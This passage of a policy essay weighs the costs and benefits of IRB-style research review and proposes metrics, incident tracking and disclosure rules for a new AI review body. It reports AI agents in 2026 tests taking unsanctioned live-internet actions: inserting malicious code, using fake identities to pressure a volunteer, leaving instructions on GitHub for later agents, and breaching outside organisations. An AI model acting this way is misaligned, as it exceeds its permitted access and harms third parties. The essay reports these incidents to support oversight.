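| e | 30% to 80% | −$1 million to +$9 million |
| C | $12 million to $5 million | −$2 million to +$5 million |

Any of the four could reverse the conclusion, but p and H affect it most because their ranges are the widest. Reporting only the $3 million figure would hide this.

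Ranges can also be used to estimate the value of a measurement. With the other best guesses unchanged, suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1%, in which case the regime loses $6 million a year, and a 10% chance that p is 10%, in which case it gains $93 million. On average, it gains $3.9 million a year, but an evaluator who used only the most likely value of p would wrongly reject it. If she could find out p first, she would keep the regime only if p were 10%, and the average gain would rise to $9.3 million. Knowing p is therefore worth up to $5.4 million a year, more than three-quarters of the regime's cost.

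### The next project

A regime can break even overall and still waste most of its effort. In the first example, each harm costs $1 million, and review prevents 70% of harm at a cost of $7,000 per project. The 1% average chance of harm could come from 100 risky projects with a 9.1% chance and 900 others with a 0.1% chance.

| | 100 risky projects | 900 low-risk projects |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $6.37 million | $0.63 million |
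| Burden | $0.70 million | $6.30 million |
| Net result | +$5.67 million | −$5.67 million |

At $7,000 a review, a project is worth reviewing only if its own chance of harm is at least 1%. A review body can't tell from the average whether the next project meets that test. In practice, the body would gain less than $5.67 million by dropping the 900 reviews, because someone would have to sort the projects and would sometimes make mistakes, and the office would still have many of its fixed costs.

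The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a very low-risk study on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His hospital already used a questionnaire to screen patients for bipolar disorder, and he wanted to record how often its results matched doctors' diagnoses. The review board eventually demanded 27 changes, and the four doctors on the team gave up. This is Alexander's own account, and he has a grievance. But the study would only have recorded existing care, so there was little harm to prevent, and the hospital may never have learned whether its questionnaire worked.

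The same reasoning applies to how thoroughly a body reviews a project. Suppose that in the first example a lighter review would prevent 60% of the harm for $3 million. Full review breaks even, but the extra $4 million it costs prevents only another $1 million of harm. Hyman argues for comparing marginal cost with marginal benefit in this way, and he thinks institutions will tend to review too much. A bad approval can lead to lawsuits and headlines, whereas the people a blocked study would have helped usually never hear of it. He quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

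### Whitney's estimate for the United States

Simon Whitney, who devised the ISIS-2 calculation with Schneider, later wrote *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book about IRBs. According to Alexander's review of the book, federal regulators began shutting down research at leading universities in 1998, sometimes over trivial faults, which frightened institutions into much stricter review. Alexander reports that the stricter system probably prevents a single-digit number of deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. He also gives a "low confidence" estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 American deaths a year from IRB-related delays, but it isn't clear whether the estimate is his or Whitney's.

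| Input | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known unexpected deaths in research | 5 in 25 years | Review failed to prevent these |
| Running IRBs | $100 million a year | Probably far too low |
| Delay and compliance | $1.5 billion a year | Covers the whole system, not the stricter part |
| Delays to Australian cancer trials | 60 deaths a year | Credits all progress to the delayed research |
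| ISIS-2 | 6,000 deaths | One trial, in the 1980s |
| Blocked COVID-19 challenge trials | Tens of thousands of deaths | IRBs may not have blocked them |

The five deaths happened despite review, but the break-even condition depends on the harm that review prevented. If review prevents a share e of such deaths, the five that remain imply 5 × e ÷ (1 − e) prevented deaths. That is five deaths if e is 50% and 495, or about 20 a year, if e is 99%. The five are also only the cases that made news, so the true number may be higher. If it were 20 times as high and review stopped 99% of deaths, review would prevent about 400 a year. The 99% rate is a generous assumption. Hyman describes a test in which researchers sent three flawed medical protocols to 32 university boards, 22 of which took part, and concluded that the boards caught only the most glaring problems.

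So the low estimate of prevented deaths could be wrong by a factor of hundreds without reaching 10,000 a year. The weakest step is extrapolating from a few examples to a yearly total. The ISIS-2 deaths happened once, so 10,000 deaths a year would require nearly two such trials every year, and 100,000 would require about 17, but Whitney and Schneider called the trial unusual. The Australian figure scales up to only about 800 cancer deaths a year in the United States, which has about 13 times as many people. On the challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, Alexander wrote in a follow-up post that "the government wouldn't allow them to participate".

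The inputs also don't match the claim about stricter review. ISIS-2 finished enrolling a decade before 1998, in a period Whitney regards as a golden age for IRBs. He wants to return to that system rather than abolish review, so he needs to count the extra deaths that the tightening caused and prevented. The most relevant evidence in Alexander's review comes from two studies that OHRP stopped after 1998. In one, nurses in Michigan hospitals reminded doctors to follow a safety checklist, and the study saved about 1,500 lives once it resumed and finished. OHRP held it up for six months over consent and local approval, and Alexander concedes that nobody knows how many people died as a result. The other was a trial of how much fluid to give patients on ventilators, which OHRP kept closed for about a year even though an expert panel had unanimously endorsed it.

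The evidence supports the direction of Whitney's claim better than its size. Even 800 deaths a year from delay would be twice the generous estimate of lives saved. The spending is also hard to justify by deaths prevented alone. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US agencies use in weighing safety rules, review would have to prevent 160 deaths a year to justify $1.6 billion. The true cost is probably higher, since government staffing figures imply about $1.4 billion a year for IRB staff. But if Hunter is right that researchers do other useful work while they wait, delay could cause very few deaths.

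Nobody has the data to settle this, including Whitney. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten published after the review, he calls the subject "a largely data-free zone" and says he knows of no IRB that tries to record how many abusive proposals it turned down. The effect of deterrence is just as unclear. The bioethicist Robert Klitzman, asked in IRB Advisor's *The Ethics Police* whether IRBs had deterred research like the Tuskegee study, said that complete data don't exist.

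### What review owes people who are not injured

Defenders of IRBs can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because a tally of deaths leaves out consent, dignity and the fair selection of participants. The women in Gray's labour-drug study who didn't know they were research subjects were wronged even if the drug did them no harm. First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011) makes this objection to Whitney and Schneider. It argues that people have put the protection of subjects above the speed of research since the Nuremberg Code, and that cost-benefit analysis would weaken that priority.

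One of Alexander's readers made a stronger version of the objection. The law and most people's morality distinguish between harming someone and failing to help them. If only the number of lives mattered, a board would have to approve a lethal experiment on unwilling people whenever its results would save more people than it killed. Alexander replied that nobody is close to proposing this, and that a more common problem is that patients who want to join a trial aren't allowed to. He would be content with a system that counted each such refusal as a harm, even if it ignored lives saved. This reply is strong because it rests on the patient's right to choose, not on a count of lives.

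In *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight* (2012), the philosopher Alex John London defends review without assuming that participants need protecting from their own choices. He draws on the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones become wary of them all. Volunteers similarly can't inspect a protocol for themselves, so a reckless researcher can drive them away from careful researchers. In *For the Common Good* (2021), London describes oversight as credible assurance that research respects participants as free and equal.

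The effect of lost trust can be measured in time, like the delay from review. Suppose a scandal cuts the rate of enrolment by 10%. A trial that would have taken 30 months to fill would then take more than 33, and the added time is longer than San Diego's median approval time of 86 days. If review prevents such scandals, it also saves research time.

The evidence that review creates trust is thinner. In *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, Vietnamese students judged whether to trust a challenge study partly by whether it had robust regulatory oversight. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data for research*, a systematic review, finds that people's trust in researchers and oversight bodies affects their support for research on health data. Men in the focus groups of *Let's get the best quality research we can* became more willing to let researchers use medical records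 without consent once they understood the safeguards. But these studies record what people say, not whether they enrol. Boards also can't do much to reassure people who have never heard of them. Luthardt, Evans and colleagues, in *Proceedings of Advancing the Science of Community Engaged Research (CEnR)*, call IRBs "largely mysterious" to many communities, and only hypothesise that showing residents how a board works would raise their confidence.

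### Measuring rights

An evaluator could measure part of each of these benefits.

| Benefit | What an evaluator could measure | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Share of participants who can name the main risk and know they may refuse | Whether better information would have changed their choice |
| Fair selection | How participants differ from the people likely to benefit | Whether a given difference is unjust |
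| Dignity | Whether participants felt respected and free to leave | Wrongs that participants never discover |
| Public trust | Enrolment before and after a change in review | Scandals that never happened |

Boards could also count the disputes they resolve. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, some researchers refuse to pay for acceptable work. Workers told Alexander that writing to the researcher's IRB, or just mentioning the IRB, often settled the matter. These are anonymous recollections, but they describe a benefit that an injury count would not include.

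Critics answer that if a rule is defended as protecting rights, there must still be evidence that it does. Consent forms are their best example. Epstein and Lasagna gave people one of three forms, of different lengths, for the same hypothetical procedure. According to Alexander, those with the short form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as those with the longest one, and were less likely to overlook a reason in their own medical history not to take part. In a separate survey of 144 research subjects, most thought the form was meant to protect the scientist and the institution from liability. If a board lengthens a form to improve consent and fewer people understand it, the change is bad for both rights and lives, so there is no trade-off between them.

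In the break-even condition, an argument from rights raises H, the weight of each violation, but it can't raise e. Suppose a $7 million regime covers 50,000 participants and raises the share who understand the main risk from 60% to 90%. It informs 15,000 more people at about $470 each. Someone who refuses to put a price on consent can still judge whether that cost is reasonable and whether another method would achieve the same result for less. If the share stays at 60%, the regime has not improved consent, however much consent matters.

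London's work suggests a reply. He cites Philip Pettit's idea that a person subject to someone else's arbitrary power is unfree even if that power is never used against her. An independent check on researchers would then have value even before it changed any outcome. But the check is real only if the board would refuse an abusive project. The board that unanimously approved GAO's fake surgical device would not have protected participants in a real study. An evaluator can test whether a board would refuse abusive projects by including consent violations as well as physical dangers in mock protocols.

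## What an AI review body should measure and publish in its first year

An AI review body could collect better evidence of protection than IRBs have, because AI experiments leave better records than drug trials. When an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) works on a task, the software can record every command and message. An evaluator can search these transcripts for near misses months later, in both reviewed and unreviewed projects.

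Suppose a new body reviews AI experiments before they begin and decides on 200 projects in its first year. Most get a light or standard review. The full panel reviews the riskiest, such as tests that give an agent live internet access with its safeguards off.

### The minimum record

| Measure | Definition | Numerator ÷ denominator | Source | Published | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days by risk route | Calendar days from submission to final decision, split between the body and the researcher | Projects decided within 30, 60 and 90 days ÷ all projects submitted at least that long ago, including withdrawn ones | Time stamps | Quarterly | Returning files over trivial points to stop the clock |
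| Hours | Staff, panel and researcher time that the review takes | Total hours ÷ projects submitted | Time logs and a question to researchers | Quarterly | Reporting only the body's own hours |
| Outcome of every inquiry | What became of each first contact, including projects dropped before submission | Inquiries with each outcome ÷ all inquiries | Numbered log and follow-up calls | Quarterly | Presenting a high rejection rate as rigour |
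| Modifications | Each required change, coded by type | Changes carried out ÷ changes audited | Decision letters, settings and network logs | Yearly | Splitting one request into several |
| Mock protocols | Planted flaws that reviewers made the applicant fix | Flaws fixed ÷ flaws planted, and sound projects obstructed ÷ sound projects sent | Outside evaluator | Yearly | Coaching reviewers on last year's flaws |
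| Agreement | Two panels review the same project separately | Same decisions ÷ projects reviewed twice | Random sample | Yearly | Approving everything, which produces perfect agreement |
| Incidents and near misses | Events on a published list, graded by severity and traced to a decision | Projects with an event ÷ projects followed up, separately for reviewed and unreviewed work | Developers' reports and a search of transcripts | Yearly, with serious events sooner | Searching less |

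Parts of this record copy existing practice. Boston University already publishes how many days review takes by route every quarter, and English ethics committees have reviewed the same applications so that their decisions could be compared. The rest of the table and the timetable and thresholds below are inferred from evidence on IRBs. Nobody appears to have tested the whole set on AI research.

The time researchers spend on applications is the easiest missing data to collect. Boston University's six-question survey of investigators has no question about how long the application took. Adding one would let researchers report their hours while they still remember them.

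The log of inquiries matters because a report that starts with decisions can look complete while omitting projects that researchers abandoned earlier. Suppose the new body receives 260 inquiries. Thirty fall outside its remit, researchers drop 15 before submitting them and withdraw nine during review, and six are pending at the end of the year. Of the remaining 200, the body approves 118 unchanged, modifies 79 and rejects three. Its rejection rate is 1.5%, which leaves out the 24 projects that researchers dropped or withdrew.

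The codes for modifications should fit AI research, and could be containment (what the agent can reach), safeguards, monitoring, model access, and wording. Evidence that researchers made a change is often easier to get than in medicine. For example, if the body required a short list of permitted websites, the network log will show whether the agent could reach others. Checking is worthwhile because authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of the ICLR resubmissions that Nishi and colleagues examined.

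### What the incidents of 2026 can be used to count

The body also has to define what counts as a project, or its denominators will be as unreliable as the protocol counts in the federal IRB registry. One AI evaluation can consist of hundreds of runs. The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, shows how much the choice of unit matters.

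In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI found that agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

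| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** |

The 8% is an average over the mix of models AISI chose, so it would change with a different mix and is not a rate for the AI industry. At the same rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have included about 26 with unsanctioned action.

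The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the public can't buy the models in that form. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

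The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The standard 95% interval for nine runs in 43 is 11% to 35%, but it assumes independence, so the true uncertainty is wider. A review body that counts projects would record the whole evaluation as one project with one serious near miss.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its figures are still more useful than most, because it also reports the runs in which nothing went wrong and the conditions of the test. Another laboratory could repeat the challenge with tighter network controls and see how far the 21% rate falls.

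The same account gives two measures of response, the time taken to detect a problem and the time taken to stop it. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed on the morning of July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Publishing only the second measure would make the response look very quick, although the agents had been active for up to three days.

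Some incidents take months to surface. In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A second-quarter report published on time would have missed any breach not yet discovered. A review body should therefore correct the counts for earlier quarters in each new report and show both the old and new figures.

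### Tracing an incident to a decision

A count of incidents becomes much more useful if the evaluator also finds out which decision let each one happen.

| What the evaluator finds | What probably needs to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody submitted the project for review | Which projects the rules cover |
| Reviewers missed the danger | Their expertise, or the time they have |
| Reviewers saw the danger and accepted it | The standard for approval |
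| Researchers did not carry out the approved design | Checks after approval |
| The model improved after reviewers accepted the risk | When an approval expires |

AISI's case fits the last row. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If a review body had approved a test like Anthropic's as an isolated test, the misconfiguration would be a failure to carry out the approved design.

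The evaluator should also trace a sample of uneventful projects. If reviewers allowed open internet access in 40 projects and one went wrong, the decision will look careless to anyone who reads only that project's file. The other 39 files show how often the same decision did no harm.

Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work also needs care. Suppose an evaluator finds near misses in six of 200 reviewed projects and two of 200 unreviewed ones. If the riskiest projects were the ones sent to review, that could explain the higher rate among reviewed projects. A fairer comparison would match projects by features such as internet access and the model's abilities, and use the same transcript search for both groups.

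### Pauses as records of delay

AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment, and a hold on the company's largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models in September, with no fixed end date.

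Safety concerns caused these delays, but "several weeks" is too vague for a burden estimate. A usable entry would give the start and end dates, the work that stopped, the staff and computers left idle, the condition for resuming, and who decided. If a review body orders a 30-day hold and the developer had already planned to stop for 14 of those days, the order adds only 16 days of delay, and the body can claim only the protection those 16 days provide.

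Forty days is a realistic length for a thorough review, since it is WashU's median for studies that go to the full board. AI models change a good deal in that time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles about every four months (122 days). At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/122) over a wait of t days, or by about a quarter over 40 days.

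| Wait | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 19% |
| 40 days | 26% |
| 90 days | 67% |
| One year | About eightfold |

These figures measure the length of tasks, not how dangerous a model is, and the trend may not last. They also don't mean that a developer loses 26% of its progress to a 40-day review, since staff can work on other projects unless each project depends on the one before it.

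Going by the last row, an approval re-examined yearly, as under the Common Rule, could stay in force while task length doubled three times. An AI approval should therefore name the model and its settings and lapse when either changes substantially.

A review body can use its own records to help decide how long a review should last. The executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary federal vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. To choose between these limits, one would want to know how many serious flaws reviewers find after day 30. Suppose a body running 40-day reviews recorded the day on which reviewers raised each concern, and found that 46 of 50 serious ones came up by day 20. The second half of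 the review would have found the other four. Those four might be the worst, so the body should record severity too.

### What current rules make public

| Rule | What the public can see | What goes to officials or company boards | Measures protection? | Measures burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Counts some harms | No |
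| New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks and other disclosures | Incident reports | Counts some harms | No |
| EU AI Act | A summary of a general-purpose model's training data | Reports of serious incidents with the most powerful models | Records some harms | No |
| June 2026 US executive order | No required results | Early access to models | No published measure | No |
| White House accord | No required results | Auditors' findings, which go to a board committee | Tests of controls, unpublished | No |

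None of these rules requires anyone to estimate how much harm it prevents or how many days and hours it takes up. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to producing evidence about harm. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and early choices, such as how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages those risks for years.

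A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The office must publish anonymised and aggregated information every year. The first annual report is due January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

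That report will give a number of incidents without a denominator, and the number will be small, because a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists other categories, which cover harm from a catastrophic risk and, in some cases, a model that deceives people to get around its controls. A California Assembly analysis shows that amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that cause harm, which excludes many near misses. The law therefore didn't cover OpenAI's hack of the company Hugging Face in July, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A first report with no critical incidents would not show that there were no serious ones.

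The state may widen the definition. In September Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to include loss-of-control incidents like the hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has asked for a similar change, including a duty to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The recommendations that resulted from Newsom's order, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

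Independent testing during development would bring California close to having a research review regime, so this is the right time to add four fields to the form: when the event began, when the developer noticed it, how many comparable runs passed without an event, and whether anyone had reviewed the project. These fields are inferred from the AISI and Anthropic cases, and filling them in would take a developer little extra work once it had investigated.

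SB 53's other disclosures describe intentions more than results. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* lists what a developer must publish with a new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.

AEI groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's. New York's law takes effect on the day California's first report is due. The EU's law also records harm that has happened, since it defines a serious incident as one that leads to outcomes such as death or serious damage to property. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it does little to measure the work a research review body would examine.

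The White House accord of September 2026 includes a test of protection, but companies need not share the results outside the company. Six companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor has to assess whether the controls and monitoring work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might attempt ten attacks on its controls and another's a thousand, in which case two reports of "no serious failures" would mean very different things.

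### Secrecy and the enhanced-pathogen reviews

Developers and officials can fairly object that publishing incident details might help attackers or competitors. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information and exempts incident reports from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) points out that anonymised reports will not tell the public which models pose a threat.

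The US review of enhanced-pathogen research is a useful precedent for a regime with few cases and strong reasons for secrecy. Under a 2017 framework, a group in the health department reviewed proposals for funding if the research was expected to create or use pathogens made more dangerous. It reviewed only three projects in roughly the first five years. The public learned from the journal *Science* in 2019 that the group had approved two influenza projects the year before. The department did not release the reviews, saying they contained proprietary information and details of grant competitions. In a January 2023 report, GAO recommended that the department share non-sensitive information about the process, including the reviewers' expertise.

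Statistics about three projects would not have helped much. Even if all three had finished without an accident, the true accident rate could have been as high as 63%, since at that rate there is still a 5% chance that three projects in a row finish safely. With so few cases, outsiders need a short account of each one, covering the danger reviewers saw, the benefit they expected, the conditions they set and whether the researchers met them. Outsiders also need to know how many proposals officials decided not to send to the group, because a narrow definition of what needs review can leave it with almost no cases.

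ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged similar openness about AI by asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. The case for publishing it is strong, because a framework can set out criteria and procedures without including the technical details of any attack.

An AI review body could sort its information by how long it needs to stay secret. It could publish definitions, criteria and counts on schedule, and case summaries once the developer has fixed the weakness. Instructions for an attack could stay secret permanently. AISI did roughly this. Before publishing, it warned GitHub and helped remove what the agents had left behind, but it still named the two models and gave the number of runs for each.

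Removing names won't always hide a developer when only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The body should tell companies at the start that it can't guarantee anonymity. It should also publish how many items it withheld and why, and let the outside evaluator read them all.

### Timetable

| When | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before opening | The body publishes its definitions, evaluation plan and tests for dropping rules, and appoints an outside evaluator | Inference |
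| Before opening | The evaluator searches a sample of old transcripts for near misses and records how long projects take without review | AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the rest is inference |
| Every quarter | The body publishes days, hours and the outcome of every inquiry, with corrections to earlier quarters | Boston University's quarterly figures, with corrections added by inference |
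| During the year | The evaluator mixes mock protocols into the queue and sends some projects to two panels | Tests of IRBs and English ethics committees |
| Month 15 | The evaluator publishes the first annual outcome report, after three months of extra follow-up | Inference from Anthropic's late discoveries |
| Month 18 | The body applies its tests and announces which rules it will keep, loosen, tighten or drop | Inference |

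The body should measure the baseline before every developer has changed its behaviour because of the new regime, since nobody can observe past projects afterward. Old transcripts preserve part of that evidence, so as soon as the body announces its plans, it should ask developers to keep them.

An AI review body should publish its first-year results even if the sample is small. Bernstein and colleagues published results from Stanford's ethics review after 41 proposals, and they used interviewers from outside both the review panel and the funding programme.

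### A year with 200 reviews and no incident

If none of the 200 projects the new body reviews causes a serious incident in the first year, then by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or three harmful projects a year. It could be twice that if the body's monitoring catches only half of such incidents.

Waiting for more data helps less here than in medicine. The body would need 3,000 reviews without an incident to bring the limit down to 0.1%, which would take 15 years. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would double 45 times in that time, so the early projects would be poor evidence about the later ones.

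Other measures are more informative in the first year. These results are invented. The ranges are 95% intervals, except in the incident row, which uses the 3/n limit.

| Measure | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a serious incident | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.5% |
| Projects with a near miss | 10 of 200 | 3% to 9% |
| Risk changes carried out | 27 of 30 audited | 74% to 97% |
| Planted flaws fixed | 28 of 40 | 55% to 82% |
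| Same decision from both panels | 32 of 40 | 65% to 90% |

A review body that approved everything without reading it could report the same incident figures as an excellent one, but it would fix none of the planted flaws.

Review bodies in several states could pool their figures if they used the same definitions. Three bodies with 200 clean reviews each would lower the limit to 0.5%, provided all 600 projects were different. A few large developers are likely to report the same project or incident to California, New York and Illinois, so each project and incident needs an identification number shared across the states.

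### When to loosen or drop a rule

A rule is easier to judge if the body states in advance what evidence would lead it to change the rule. Suppose every experiment that gives an agent internet access must go to the full panel. The body could announce that it will test a lighter route if the panel reviews 150 such projects without requiring any change that reduces risk. By the same 3/n rule, that result would imply that fewer than about 2% of these projects need such a change. At 40 hours of staff and researcher time each, the 150 reviews would take 6,000 hours.

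Developers may be designing safer experiments only because they know the panel will review them. To find out, the body should move a random half of these projects to the lighter route for a year, keep the other half with the panel, and test both routes with planted flaws. If the lighter route finds about as many flaws as the panel and near misses don't increase, the body can loosen the rule for everyone. If a serious near miss on the lighter route involves something the panel would normally have caught, the body should restore the rule at once.

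This test is suitable only where the worst likely outcome is moderate. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, the break-even rate was about one project in 700,000, and a clean record of 150 projects cannot rule that out. For experiments with such severe potential outcomes, the body should test whether a cheaper review finds the same planted flaws, and keep the full panel until one does.

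The body should publish a decision on each rule every two years, with its reasons. If it keeps a rule without evidence, it should have to say so and describe how it is trying to get some. This is better than letting rules expire automatically unless the body can show that they work, as some people would prefer. Automatic expiry would stop useless rules from lasting for decades, but it would also remove rules against rare disasters whether or not they worked, because evidence of their benefit is the hardest to collect.

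### Gaming the figures

Any of these measures can mislead once people's jobs or reputations depend on it. Publishing them in pairs makes them harder to game, because dishonestly improving one figure tends to worsen the other. The body should publish review days with the share of planted flaws fixed, so that it can't speed up unnoticed by reading less carefully, and incident counts with the amount of searching done to find them.

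Suppose a developer finds ten near misses in one year by searching a random half of its transcripts, and six the next year by searching a random fifth. The published count falls by 40%, but the estimated total across all transcripts rises from 20 to 30.

Developers can also split a risky experiment into several harmless-looking applications, or describe it so that it qualifies for the light route. The evaluator can check for this by reclassifying a random sample of light-route projects from their transcripts. If 12 of 60 needed the full panel, the body's light-route figures cover a riskier group of projects than readers would expect from the label.

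Who evaluates the review body matters as much as what they measure. California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Such organisations would have the skills to evaluate a review body, but they may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass developers who pay them fees or a review body that can dismiss them. A legislature or an audit office could appoint the evaluator for a fixed term of several years, with a separate budget and the right to publish without the body's approval.
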